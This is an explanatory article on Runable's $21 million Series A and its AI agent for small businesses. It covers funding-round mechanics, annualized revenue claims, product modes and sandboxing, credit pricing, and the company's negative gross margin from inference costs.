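# Runable's $21 million Series A and its AI agent for small businesses

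## What Runable is and how to read a startup funding round

On 26 August 2026 Runable, a startup in Bengaluru, India, announced that it had raised $21 million in a Series A. A Series A is a startup's first large sale of shares to venture capital investors after its seed round. The venture firms Susquehanna Venture Capital and Nexus Venture Partners co-led the round, and two earlier backers, Together Fund and Array VC, invested again. Runable sells small businesses an AI agent that builds websites, apps and documents and increasingly tries to find them customers. According to Rediff's *Runable Raises $21 Million To Expand AI Agent Platform Capabilities* (2026), which carries a report by the news agency PTI, the company plans to spend the money on more marketing channels, better measurement and campaign repairs that the agent starts on its own. Some of the money will also go to hiring and to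 Runable Academy, a free course for business owners.

### An agent, a chatbot and a website builder

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty prominent systems, uses four tests instead of a single definition. The software has to do most of a task without constant supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change something outside the conversation, and handle loosely worded requests. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) got a short definition from Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic: "models using tools in a loop". In other words, an AI agent is software in which a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) plans a task, uses tools, reads the results and continues until it finishes or needs a person. The tools are ordinary computer functions, such as running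 code, searching the web or publishing a page.

A typical Runable user might be a two-person cleaning firm that wants a website where customers can book a visit. Pulse 2.0's *Runable Raises $21 Million Series A* lists cleaning companies among the users and puts the usual team at about two people.

A chatbot can advise the owners. If they ask what a booking page needs, they get a sensible list, perhaps with some code, and then have to work out where to put it. Runable offers this too, as Chat Mode. Its *Agent Mode vs Chat Mode vs Plan Mode* explains that Chat Mode gives the user text but cannot run code, search the web or build anything.

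A traditional website builder gives the owners templates and ready-made parts. They choose a layout, drag a booking form onto the page, connect a payment account and type in their prices. The result can be good, but the owners do the work themselves and can have only what the builder's makers anticipated.

With an agent, the owners describe the site they want and then mostly wait. Runable's *How the agent works* describes the steps for a fitness studio, which would be nearly the same for the cleaning firm. The owners first answer the agent's questions about whether customers pay online, whether the timetable comes from a database, and whether the page should have a map. The agent then writes the code, runs it on an isolated computer and shows a live preview. The owners ask for changes in plain words, such as "no bookings on Sundays", and publish the site. According to Runable's *What is AI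 Websites*, the finished site has a public address, a database that can hold the bookings, card payments through the payment company Stripe, and visitor statistics.

Suppose the first version of the booking form fails because it cannot reach the database. A chatbot would stop after writing the faulty code. In an agent, the loop sends the error message back to the model, which writes a correction and runs the form again, and the owners may never know about the failure. But a mistake that raises no error can go uncorrected. If the form lets two customers book the same time, the firm will probably not find out until the day of the appointment.

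Runable's agent builds websites, among other things, so the line between agents and website builders is blurrier than the marketing suggests. One useful test is whether the programmer or the model decides the next step. In *Building effective agents*, Willison praises an essay by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic for its clear definitions. They separate "workflows", in which programmers fix the path beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and chooses its tools. By that test, a website builder that uses a language model to fill in a template is not an agent.

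Runable itself distinguishes its product by what it does after the site goes live. SiliconANGLE's *Runable raises $21M to realize small businesses’ growth vision using AI agents* (2026) lists advertising on ChatGPT, Google and other platforms, social media posts, cold emails and voice calls. "Nobody starts a business because they want a landing page," Umesh Kumar, the chief executive, told the press. He has a point, because a booking site that nobody visits brings the cleaning firm no bookings. This marketing is also the hardest part of the product to judge from outside.

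### How a round works

A startup that spends more than it earns can cover the difference by selling part of the company to venture capital funds. Staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), describe the usual order of funding rounds in a glossary for small companies. The seed round comes first. Its money often comes from friends, wealthy individuals or early-stage funds, and may pay for product development and market research. A Series A often supports a company that already has some customers and a proof of concept. Series B, C and so on follow. These names are conventions and don't guarantee anything about the company.

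One investor usually leads a round, negotiating the price and terms with the founders and commonly putting in the largest sum. The other investors then join on the same or similar terms. Co-leads share the lead's role. Outsiders can learn a little from who led the round, because that firm had the most reason to examine the company before agreeing on a price.

A company does not always receive the full amount announced in a funding round. Primary shares are new shares that the company issues and sells, so it can spend the money on staff and computing. Secondary shares are existing shares sold by a founder, an employee or an early investor, who keeps the money. If a startup announces a $10 million round and $2 million of that bought founders' shares, the company receives $8 million. SiliconANGLE and Pulse 2.0 report Runable's $21 million without a split between primary and secondary shares.

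Then there is the price. The pre-money valuation is the worth that the company and its investors agree on before the new money arrives, and the post-money valuation is the worth just afterwards, with the new money included:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation

"New money" here means primary money, since a secondary sale adds nothing to the company's account. The SEC glossary gives the example of an investor who offers $250,000 at a valuation of $1 million. If that valuation is pre-money, the company is worth $1.25 million after the deal and the investor owns 20%. If it is post-money, the founders' part was worth only $750,000 and the investor owns 25%.

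Peter Walker's *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (2026) covers recent rounds by software companies that keep their shareholder records with Carta. The median Series A raised $14.4 million at a valuation of $80 million, and the median dilution, the drop in existing holders' percentage when a company issues new shares, was 18%. Runable's $21 million round is about 46% larger than the median, but that does not by itself mean the company has a high valuation. Carta's *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* explains that round size, valuation and dilution depend on one another, so a company can raise a large round at a high valuation or by selling a larger share of itself.

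Venture investors can also reasonably agree to a valuation higher than they think anyone would pay for the company. They typically receive preferred stock, which often gives them the right to get their money back before the founders and employees get anything. Suppose investors pay $10 million for 20% of a startup, at a $50 million post-money valuation, and a buyer later acquires the whole company for $12 million. With that right, the investors can take their $10 million first, leaving $2 million for everyone else.

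### Growing revenue, losing money

Startups often announce annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription revenue projected over a year. Runable's best-known figure, $2 million within three weeks, is ARR. If a company sells an agent to 1,000 cleaning firms at $30 a month, its monthly revenue is $30,000 and its ARR is $360,000, even if it opened last month and has received only $30,000 so far. If 300 of the firms cancel once their booking sites are up, ARR drops to $252,000. The SEC glossary has an entry for revenue but not for ARR, and companies have considerable freedom in how they count ARR.

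Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If each cleaning firm pays $30 and costs $12 to serve, the gross margin is 60%. Salaries, rent and advertising come out of what remains, so a company can have a high gross margin and still lose money.

The main direct cost of an AI agent is inference, which means running an already trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the process in which an AI generates outputs from a given input. Suppliers usually charge by the token, the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. At an invented price of $2 per million tokens, a 3,000-token chat about booking pages would cost the company 0.6 cents.

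Building the site costs far more, mostly because the agent sends the model the whole history of the job at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens and the booking site takes 50 steps. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, which adds up to 2.55 million tokens, or $5.10. If it read everything only once, the bill would be 20 cents. A job of 100 steps comes to 10.1 million tokens and about $20, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost. Suppliers often charge less for text the model has just read, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

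Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran an agent with eight different models on 500 actual software problems, four times each. The agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and input tokens accounted for most of the cost. On the same problem, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another. Spending more did not reliably improve the results, since the expensive runs involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. The models also predicted their own token use poorly and underestimated it. The study tested repairs to existing programs, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used, so the factor of 1,200 can't be assumed to hold for a cleaning firm's website, although the rereading and the variation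 in cost are more likely to carry over.

A flat subscription fits such costs badly. If 900 of the 1,000 cleaning firms paying $30 a month cost $10 each to serve, and the other 100, who keep asking for changes, cost $310 each, the average cost is $40. Nine customers in ten are profitable, yet the company loses an average of $10 a month per customer, and its gross margin is minus 33%. With ten times as many customers in the same proportions, ARR rises to $3.6 million and the monthly loss, before salaries, rises from $10,000 to $100,000. Investors may accept this for a while if they expect inference to get cheaper or prices to rise. Because their money can cover the losses while ARR grows, an ARR figure means little without the gross margin.

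A company can also limit use. Runable charges in credits, its own billing unit, and deducts more of them for more expensive models and more complex work. It runs models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and does not let customers use their own accounts with those suppliers, so Runable initially pays for the inference. Credits limit how much a heavy user can cost the company, but whether they bring in more than the inference costs depends on how Runable prices them.

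### What an announcement can establish

The investors can confirm that the round happened, what each of them paid and on what terms. Pulse 2.0 quotes named people at Nexus and Together Fund and an adviser to Susquehanna, and a startup would be reckless to invent those statements. The announcement is therefore good evidence that the round took place and of who backed it.

Runable's revenue, margins and user numbers come from the company itself. Its investors may well have checked them, since prospective investors typically carry out due diligence, a review of a company's legal and financial disclosures, and can ask for records that the public never sees. But none of the three investors quoted in Pulse 2.0 gives a figure for Runable's revenue, and all three represent firms that gain if the company looks successful. An audit, in which an independent accountant examines the financial statements,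 would be stronger evidence, but a press release does not require one. Several outlets printed the same numbers, which adds little support because they were reporting the same announcement.

Some of the product claims are easier to test. Anyone who pays for a month can ask the agent to build a booking site and check the result. Testing whether the agent's advertising earns a cleaning firm more than it costs would take records from many businesses over many months.

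User counts in a single funding announcement can differ widely. Runable reports 1.5 million users, and its homepage calls them "customers", according to Findstack. Shubham Gupta of Together Fund, who has backed the company since the idea stage, refers to "thousands of users who run their business on Runable". Both figures can be true because a registered user is anyone who has opened an account. Someone who signed up for the free plan, asked one question and never came back could count towards the 1.5 million without ever having run a business on Runable.

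## 2025 to early 2026: the founding, the change of product and how the agent works

Umesh Kumar and Saksham Sarda founded Runable in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Runable raises $21 million to help small businesses grow with AI agents* (2026). Kumar had already sold one startup, SkoolStream, whose software let coaching institutes and independent teachers hold classes and set tests online under their own brand. He founded it in 2020 with Parveen Garg and Sahil Jindal, and Bodhi AI, an education company in Jaipur, had bought it by March 2022, according to Stephen Soulunii's *School Management Service Provider Bodhi AI Acquires Kota-based SkoolStream* (2022), which doesn't give the price.

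According to Kumar's profile on Product Hunt, a website where makers present new products, he built SkoolStream in his dorm room at the Indian Institute of Technology in Roorkee, and Bodhi AI bought it before he finished his degree. He then worked at the software company Salesforce, which he found slow. Pulse 2.0 reports that Sarda started coding at 12 and began working at 18 on decentralized payment protocols, which move money without going through a bank.

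SkoolStream's customers, like Runable's present ones, needed to be online but had no programmer. This is as true of a private maths tutor as of a two-person cleaning firm. But Runable did not at first publicly describe itself as a product for small businesses.

Together Fund, which backed Runable at the idea stage, invested again within 12 months, according to its partner Shubham Gupta. The size of the first investment is unclear. An undated early version of Runable's careers page names Together Fund and gives the total raised as "over a million dollars". A later version, online in October 2025, gives it as a "few million dollars" and names no fund. Runable may have raised more money between the two versions, or it may have described the same amount more generously. It had probably raised at least a million dollars by October 2025, but neither version gives the date or price of a seed round.

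### The early product: automating online chores

Both careers pages describe a tool for automating anything a person does online, whether on a phone, on a desktop computer or in a browser. The user would describe the result, and the software would work out how to achieve it. Runable wanted an agent "not limited by devices, APIs, or connectors". An API lets one program exchange data with another, and a connector is a ready-made link to an outside account, such as Gmail. Many websites offer neither, but software that can click and type on a screen, as a person does, can still use them.

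Runable's public code on GitHub in September 2025 fits this aim. It included the company's own copy of a virtual desktop on which a language model can operate ordinary programs, and a server for automating mobile phones.

Early instructions from Runable, still online in March 2026, explain how to have the agent check at 10 a.m. every day that the list of connectors on runable.com loads and includes Gmail, then report the result in the workplace chat program Slack. The user starts with a plain-English request to open the site, click on connectors and search for "gmail". When that works, the user asks the agent to note whether Gmail was there and post the answer in a particular Slack channel. The agent has no access to Slack yet, so it stops and asks the user to connect the account. The user does so, confirms that the message has arrived, saves the chat as a workflow and sets the time, after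 which the check runs without anyone present.

The user teaches the agent a job by going through it once in conversation, and the agent asks for access only when it reaches a step that needs it. It keeps that access afterward, and nobody approves the messages it sends on later days.

The instructions don't specify whether a saved workflow repeats the recorded steps or has the model work them out again each day. A recorded click on the search box would fail if someone moved the box. A model planning afresh might still find it, but might also make a new kind of mistake while nobody is watching.

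### The change to a general agent

In October 2025 Runable's careers page still carried the slogan "Automate Everything. Don't Repeat." By March 2026 the company was selling a broader product. Product Hunt's *Runable* (2026) dates the launch there to 11 March 2026 and describes version 2.0 as a "design first" general agent for slides, websites, reports and videos. By May 2026 the careers page headline no longer mentioned automation and instead advertised a "General AI Agent For Every Task". The shift was probably gradual, since the September 2025 code already included a template for websites.

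On his Product Hunt profile, Kumar says he started Runable because people were paying for six AI subscriptions to do what one agent should handle. That is a good reason to build a general agent, but it explains less clearly why the founders changed course and built software that looks for a Gmail connector every morning. Kumar joined Product Hunt only in March 2026, so his account probably includes some hindsight.

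The head of growth, who signs as Eshaan, gave a different account in a comment about the launch, also on Product Hunt. Eshaan wrote that Runable had reached 500,000 users in three months and that the company was struck by who they were. Small-business owners were spending whole workdays in the product, and solo developers were making websites and pitch decks in the same afternoon. According to Eshaan, users were already treating Runable as a place to make things, and the company built version 2.0 for them. This is plausible, but the comment doesn't break down the 500,000 users, and launch posts are promotional.

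Reliability may also have played a part, although neither Kumar nor Eshaan mentions it. If an agent succeeds nine times in ten, a daily check fails on about three mornings a month, and the user may not notice the failures. Failures matter much less when the same agent makes a slide deck, because the user looks at the deck before anyone else does and can ask for another attempt.

The change also affects how to read the company's later user figures. In his launch text, Kumar told three success stories, about a founder, a creator and a student with semester-long projects. The first 500,000 users, a third of the 1.5 million that Runable reported in August, signed up before or during this pitch to almost everyone. By August the company was calling itself "the operating system for small business", and SiliconANGLE reported that the company said most of its users owned small businesses. That may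 be true, but it would help to know how the company counted them.

### Modes, tiers and models

Runable rewrote its documentation as the product changed, so a detail that was right in March 2026 may have been wrong by the summer.

In May 2026 Runable offered three modes. Agent Mode, the default, did the building. Chat Mode produced only text but could analyse images and PDF files that the user attached. Plan Mode added a planning stage to Agent Mode, and the user had to approve a written plan before building began. Users chose between Agent and Chat when they opened a conversation and could not switch partway through, so an owner who had discussed a website in Chat Mode had to open a new conversation to get it built. According to Runable's FAQ that month, free accounts included only limited chat, so new users could not try the agent without paying.

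Agent Mode had three tiers, each using more credits than the last: Lite for quick edits, Pro for most work and Max for complex projects. Users could not choose the underlying model in Agent Mode, according to Runable's June 2026 documentation, though they could in Chat Mode. Runable's May 2026 list has 16 models: seven from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, three from Google and one from xAI. They ranged from small, cheap models such as GPT-5 Nano to Claude Opus 4.6, then among the most capable. Their context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, ran from 128,000 to 2 million tokens.

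The list does not match models to tiers, so Runable can switch Pro to a better model as soon as one comes out, without customers having to configure anything. It can also switch Pro to a cheaper one. If the cleaning firm's owners felt that the agent had become worse at fixing their site, they couldn't tell whether the model had changed or the job had become harder.

### From the request to an approved plan

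Suppose the owners want a site where customers can log in, book a cleaning and pay by card. They describe it in the box on Runable's home page and attach their logo and price list. In March 2026, Runable allowed up to ten files per message, each up to 25 megabytes. The owners can click a shortcut for the type of output, such as a website or a spreadsheet, or let the agent infer it from the request.

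The agent begins by checking its memory. According to Runable's June 2026 documentation, this consists of notes and images that users ask the agent to keep, and each text note can hold up to 5,000 characters. If the owners have asked it to remember their brand colours, phone number and dislike of exclamation marks, it applies these to the new site without asking again. The notes belong to the account and stay until the user deletes them. Nothing in the documentation suggests that the agent would remember by itself which of last month's customers complained. The documentation therefore supports a narrower claim than Business Standard's August report, which described a platform "sharing the same context and memory across every task".

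Next the agent loads its skills. A skill is a set of written instructions for one kind of job, with templates, design guidelines and questions to ask first. The cleaning firm's site would need at least the skills for websites, payments and user sign-in. In June 2026 Runable said it had 12 built-in skills, although its table listed 13.

These skills explain some of the agent's apparent good sense. When it asks the owners about payments before writing any code, it may be following a list that Runable's staff wrote, since the skills contain questions that the agent must ask. A fixed list is probably more dependable than relying on the model to think of everything, but it means that people decide the first steps and the model chooses most of what follows. The product also still includes templates. *How to use Runable 2.0 Agent*, a guide by Niladri Hazra published on the company's site in April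 2026, gives the example of a landing page for a coffee subscription, where the user answers the questions and then picks a template.

Users can create their own skills by describing a routine to the agent. Hazra suggests weekly client reports. These skills are similar to the old saved workflows, but a skill records how to do a job and does not by itself schedule it. According to Runable's pages, the agent saves a new skill in the sandbox, the isolated computer where it works, and also makes it available in later conversations. Every conversation has a separate sandbox, and the pages do not explain how the skill carries over.

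The next step after the first questions depends on the mode. In Agent Mode, the agent starts building once the owners answer. For a complex job, it first writes a plan in a scratchpad but doesn't wait for approval. Runable recommends Plan Mode for a site with logins, payments and a database, and the cleaning firm's site has all three.

In Plan Mode the agent searches the web for how others have built similar things, reads the attached files and asks more detailed questions. In Runable's example from May 2026, a portal for a company's clients, it asks whether clients should log in with a password or an emailed link, whether different people need different rights, and whether a client can pay part of an invoice. The agent then writes a plan that covers what it will build, in what order, with which tools, and how it will check that everything works. The owners can change the plan, and the agent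 starts building when they send a message approving it. Until then it cannot install software, generate images or video, run destructive commands, or edit any file except the plan.

This is the best moment for people who can't program to catch a mistake. They may have no opinion on the database, but they will notice if the plan has customers paying in full at booking when the firm has always billed them afterwards.

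### Building in the sandbox

Once the owners approve, the agent starts making tool calls, such as running a command or writing a file, and each call appears in the conversation. In June 2026 the conversation showed the output of each command, a notice for each new file, the changed lines in each edited file, and the sources for each web search.

Owners can stop the agent at any time by pressing a button, but they cannot block it from using a particular tool. Runable designed it to keep working in the background if the connection drops, so an owner who sees something alarming would need to press the button, because closing the laptop will not stop it.

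Seeing every step helps a cleaner less than a programmer, because few small-business owners can tell from twenty changed lines of code whether customers' addresses are now public. They can judge the live preview, which shows the site beside the conversation as the agent builds it.

The agent works in a sandbox that Runable creates for each Agent Mode conversation. As of June 2026, the sandbox included the programming languages Python and JavaScript, the Chrome browser, audio and video tools, and Git, which tracks versions of code. The sandbox keeps its contents between messages, pauses after 45 minutes without activity and resumes when the user writes again. A faulty command can ruin what is inside the sandbox, but it can't affect the owners' computer or another customer's project.

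The language model and the models that make images and video run on their suppliers' computers, and web searches go through a separate service. Anything the owners write to the agent therefore reaches at least one company besides Runable.

After every reply, the system saves a snapshot of the whole sandbox. If the owners dislike the latest change, they can roll back to an earlier message and recover the files, installed software and database contents as they were at that point. They can also branch the conversation into a new one with its own copy of the sandbox, and try a second design there without risking the first. Deleting a conversation permanently deletes its sandbox.

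Rollback restores only the sandbox, so it can't undo a message that the agent has already posted to Slack. The more outside accounts the owners connect, the less of the agent's work they can undo this way. In March 2026 Runable advertised connectors to more than 3,000 apps, including Google, Notion and the online-shop service Shopify.

### Revising and publishing the site

An owner can ask the agent for changes or, with some technical skill or help, edit the files by hand in a standard code editor.

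Runable's March 2026 instructions made publishing a separate step. The user clicked a Publish button, and the site went live at an address ending in runable.site. Later changes stayed in the preview until the user clicked the button again, so if the owners broke the booking form there, customers could still use the live version. The May page on modes also lists deployment among the agent's tasks, but the two pages don't make clear whether the agent could publish on request without the owner clicking the button.

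Most firms will want their own web address. Runable explained in June 2026 that owners enter the address in the site's dashboard, then prove it belongs to them by copying a short line of text into the settings on the website of the company that manages the address. Runable then sets up the certificate for encrypted connections automatically. Copying the line takes two minutes for someone who has done it before, but it may be the most confusing part of the whole process for anyone else.

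The owners can download the code or send it to GitHub, but in March 2026 they could not publish directly from Runable to another hosting company. To leave Runable, they would need someone who knows how to set up a site elsewhere.

In May 2026 Runable had no team accounts, which seems odd for a product whose typical customer is a team of two. Users could share a conversation, but the people they shared it with could only read it. Unless the partners in the cleaning firm shared a password, only one of them could work on the site.

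## March 2026: paid plans, $2 million in annualized revenue and the cost of serving users

The cleaning firm's owners use the same balance of credits to build their booking site, correct a typo on it and make a video advertising it. Each operation used at least one credit in the spring of 2026, according to Runable, and the owners could look up afterwards how many credits a conversation had used. Estimating this beforehand is harder because, as Findstack's *Runable Reviews* points out, the plans state how many credits a customer gets but not how many a task will take.

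### What makes an operation expensive

A simple edit in the Lite tier costs a third to a fifth as much as in Max, according to Runable's advice on saving credits. Runable bills video by the second and charges about twice as much for video with generated sound. Enlarging an image fourfold can cost up to 17 times as much as enlarging it twofold.

Part of the price is for the agent itself. Removing a photo's background with a button may cost an owner a tenth as much as asking for it in the chat, where a language model first has to process the message and select the tool.

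Vague requests also cost more. In Runable's example, a bakery owner who asks only for a website needs six to eight messages to get it, while one who names the sections, colours and font at the start needs two or three. The advice is sensible, but people who can write such a brief are probably not the ones who most need the product.

Runable says it should not charge for a generation that fails, but it doesn't refund credits already used. If a booking form runs but lets two customers book the same hour, the generation probably doesn't count as failed, so the business owner would pay for the repair.

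One of Runable's examples suggests that a credit, before rounding, covers a tenth of a cent of model use at list price. In the example, a chatbot on a customer's website answers a visitor's question using Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, with 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Runable charges the site's owner 5.5 credits, rounded up to 6. Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, so the answer would cost 0.55 cents at those prices. The example is older than the March plans and concerns chatbots on finished sites, so the rate may be different for Runable's own agent.

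### The plans and what a dollar buys

In March 2026 Runable sold Starter, Pro and Unlimited plans. By late August it had replaced them with a free plan, a cheaper Pro plan and a Max plan. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that customers get the daily credits on top of the monthly ones and use them all for 30 days.

| Plan | Price per month | Monthly credits | Daily credits | Monthly credits per dollar | Credits per dollar with daily credits |
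|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter (March) | $25 | 25,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Pro (March) | from $50 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Unlimited (March) | $200 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Free (August) | $0 | none | 1,500 | – | – |
| Pro (August) | $20 | 25,000 | 1,500 | 1,250 | 3,500 |
| Max (August) | $100 | 150,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,950 |

Every March plan gave 1,000 monthly credits per dollar. If each credit covered a tenth of a cent of model use at list prices, a subscriber who used every credit would use up the whole subscription fee, leaving nothing for hosting or payment fees. Runable may get discounts from its suppliers. It also benefits when credits go unused, because they expire at the end of the billing month.

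The daily credits in the March plans probably came on top of the monthly credits, as Findstack reports for the August plans. Runable describes them as a limit, but an Unlimited subscriber held to 1,000 a day could spend only 30,000 of the 200,000 monthly credits. If the daily credits were extra, a Starter customer could use up to 40,000 credits a month, or $40 of model use by the Haiku example, for $25.

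Runable's documentation was inconsistent in other ways. According to the list of plans, all three included every feature, but according to the support page, only Pro and Unlimited included connectors. A cleaning firm could not tell whether paying $25 would let it connect its Gmail account. The two pages also conflicted on whether extra credits were available on every plan or not at all.

Runable's support page still listed the old plans in June, so the prices probably changed between then and late August. The latest prices are from 26 August, when Findstack's *Runable Pricing* also listed annual subscriptions at $180 for Pro and $840 for Max, equivalent to $15 and $70 a month after discounts of 25% and 30%. Runable may have changed its prices again by December.

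The free plan changed the most. In May it covered only limited chat, but by August it came with up to 45,000 credits over 30 days. At the new Pro plan's rate of 1,250 monthly credits per dollar, those would cost $36, more than the Pro plan itself. Few people will use all of them, because the daily credits don't carry over and most owners don't need an agent every day, but Runable has to pay for whatever they do use.

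### Two million dollars in three weeks

Runable says it went from nothing to $2 million in ARR in three weeks. That period began when it switched on payments in March, according to Ariel Blanco's *Runable: agentes IA crecimiento empresas y USD 21M* (2026), a post for the web host Donweb that draws on TechCrunch's interview with Kumar. The claim was public by early April, when Smith repeated it from a social media post in *Runable AI Startup Hits $2M ARR in 3 Weeks*. Smith wrongly guesses in the article, which is labeled "AI-Generated", that Runable sells a tool for running code, so the article is useful only for the date.

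Annualized revenue of $2 million is about $167,000 a month. Runable could reach that with about 6,700 subscribers paying $25 a month, 830 paying $200, or a mix of the two. It reported 500,000 users around the time of the March launch, and 6,700 would be 1.3% of them. That share is believable, so the revenue claim may well be true.

It is less clear whether Runable started from zero. In February its documentation already listed paid plans at $24 to $149 a month, along with extra credits and a New Year discount of up to 60% on annual plans. The company may have advertised prices before it could take payments. It may also have had earlier subscribers and counted them again when they moved to the March plans, in which case some of the $2 million was not new.

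A bigger problem is that, three weeks after payments began, no monthly subscriber had reached a second payment, so the $2 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) assumed renewals that had not yet happened. If 40% of 6,700 Starter subscribers left before paying again and nobody replaced them, ARR would drop to about $1.2 million.

A discounted first month could make the forecast weaker still. On 20 April 2026, Runable AI, an unofficial guide to the product, found Starter on sale at $1 for the first month. If all 6,700 subscribers had joined on that offer, Runable would have received $6,700 in the first month. That comes to about $80,000 a year, compared with $2 million at the full price of $25 a month. The offer may have started after the company reached the $2 million, since Runable's March list of plans doesn't mention it and there is no other evidence that it applied in March.

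Annual plans can also distort the figure. With the 28% discount, a year of Starter cost $216 in March, so Runable would need about 9,300 such subscribers for a true ARR of $2 million. But if a company multiplied one month's receipts by 12, about 770 people buying the annual plan that month would produce the same figure, because each pays for the whole year at once. Their true ARR would be only $167,000. Nothing suggests that Runable made this mistake, but the published claim doesn't include the calculation. Blanco calls the $2 million an annualized run rate, a looser term that can also include one-off purchases such as extra credits, while Pulse 2.0 calls it annual recurring revenue.

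By late August, Runable had not disclosed its current revenue or number of paying customers, and Blanco reports that Kumar declined to give either. Companies have ordinary reasons to keep such figures private, but Runable chose to publish its $2 million in annualized revenue for March. Blanco recommends treating that figure with caution because Runable disclosed it selectively. This seems right, since revenue could have multiplied or fallen by half since March.

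### Users and paying customers

The user counts have grown quickly. Runable's homepage claimed more than 750,000 "customers" on 20 April, according to Runable AI's *AI-Powered Creation Workspace*. In August, the company said in a statement carried by Rediff that it had 1.5 million users. Blanco gives 1.7 million registered users at about the same time. The company may have rounded its figure down, used an older count or left out some accounts.

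Neither number is a count of paying customers. If 1.5 million people each paid $20 a month, Runable would take in $360 million a year, far more than the $2 million in annualized revenue it advertises.

Token use is a better measure of how active the accounts are. Blanco reports that Runable's users consumed more than 1 trillion tokens in 90 days and that paying customers accounted for 60% to 70% of this. The other 300 to 400 billion tokens, spread over nearly 1.7 million free accounts, come to roughly 200,000 each. That is less than a tenth of the 2.55 million tokens used in the hypothetical 50-step job for the booking site, which suggests that most free accounts were idle or only chatting.

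If Runable still had 6,700 paying customers, each would have used an average of about 97 million tokens over the 90 days, enough for 38 jobs of that size, or about three a week. An agency might well run that many, but a two-person cleaning firm probably wouldn't. Runable may have had many more paying customers by then, or a few heavy users may account for much of the total.

Blanco takes the paying customers' share as a good sign because it means free accounts don't produce most of the use. That is reasonable, but the same share also means Runable can't solve its cost problem just by closing the free plan.

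### A negative gross margin

Runable's gross margin is negative because it subsidizes its customers' AI use, according to Blanco, and Kumar has acknowledged this. Blanco gives no percentage.

An ARR of $2 million brings in about $493,000 over 90 days, or roughly 49 cents per million tokens if divided by 1 trillion tokens. The figure is 70 to 82 cents if only paying customers' tokens are counted, but Runable also has to pay for free users' tokens. Current revenue may be quite different from March's, and revenue per token would change in proportion. With an ARR of $6 million, Runable would have about $1.48 per million tokens.

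Whether 49 cents is enough depends on the models and on how often the agent rereads the same text. Runable's page on AI features for websites puts the saving on text that the model has recently read at 90%. Take a million tokens of which 90% are such rereading, 8% are new text for the model to read and 2% are text that it writes. At the Haiku prices, they cost:

0.90 × $0.10 + 0.08 × $1 + 0.02 × $5 = $0.27

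Runable would make money on those tokens. A model five times as expensive would raise the bill to $1.35, and Runable would lose money. With this invented mixture, Runable would break even if about a fifth of the tokens went to the expensive model. Without the discount for rereading, even the cheap model would cost $1.08.

Runable can influence that mix because it picks the models behind the agent's tiers. It could use a small model to change opening hours and an expensive one to work on the booking database. But the small model might make a mistake, and the agent would have to redo the job when the owner complains.

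Runable could also develop its own model. It has many records of similar tasks, and a small model trained on them might handle the routine ones cheaply. Training and running that model would also cost money, though, and the suppliers' next small model might be better. The company plans to hire machine learning staff, according to Rediff, but the announcement doesn't connect those hires to developing its own model.

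If free users account for 35% of the cost, closing the free plan would bring Runable to break-even only if it now spends no more than about $1.54 for every dollar it earns. The company would also lose some revenue, because the free plan brings in future subscribers.

### Whether cheaper inference would repair the margin

Kumar is counting on falling prices. Blanco reports that Runable expects inference to become up to ten times cheaper. If that happened and nothing else changed, it would almost certainly be enough. The gross margin, leaving out hosting and other direct costs, is:

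gross margin = 1 − (price per token × tokens used) ÷ revenue

Suppose Runable now spends $1.50 on inference for every dollar of revenue, a margin of minus 50%. If the price of tokens fell to a tenth of its current level, Runable would spend 15 cents and have a margin of 85%. This assumes that the number of tokens and the revenue stay the same, but both can change.

The evidence for a tenfold drop in price is weak. In December 2025 the inference company Runware claimed in a blog post that its prices were up to ten times lower than those of traditional data centres (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That figure is a vendor's best case and covers only models that Runware can run. All 16 models on Runable's May list came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so Runable would have to change models or wait for those four companies to lower their prices.

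Older models tend to get cheaper, but customers also want newer ones. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026) collects complaints made since late September by subscribers to AI coding tools. A GitHub Copilot subscriber reported that two requests to Claude Sonnet 5.5, on its highest thinking setting, used up a month's allowance and almost $8 more. A Cursor subscriber paying $200 a month said one small task with Claude Opus 5.5 used about 21% of the monthly quota. These are anecdotes from programmers, and a cleaning firm's website is simpler than most of their work, but they show how a stronger model can use up a fixed budget in a few tasks.

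Competition may force Runable to pass much of any savings on to customers, since its rivals can buy the same cheaper tokens. ChangeRadar's *Replit* tracks the prices of Replit, a company whose agent also builds apps. On 26 August 2026, the day Runable announced its round, the tracker recorded a cut in one annual plan from $25 to $17 a month, with the included model credits reduced from $25 to $20. It also lists an earlier annual price of $20 for what looks like the same plan, so the real cut may have been smaller. Either cut is smaller than the tenfold drop in inference costs that Runable hopes for.

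Replit also cut back free access in November 2026, when it closed its free plan to new users and offered eligible ones a three-day trial instead. It doesn't give a reason, but it would have had less need to do this if its costs had collapsed.

Between March and August, the price of Runable's cheapest paid plan fell from $25 to $20, while the most credits a subscriber could use in a month, including daily credits, rose from 40,000 to 70,000. If a credit still buys the same amount of model use, a customer who spends every credit now costs 75% more to serve and pays 20% less. Runable can change what a credit buys, so the increase in cost may be smaller.

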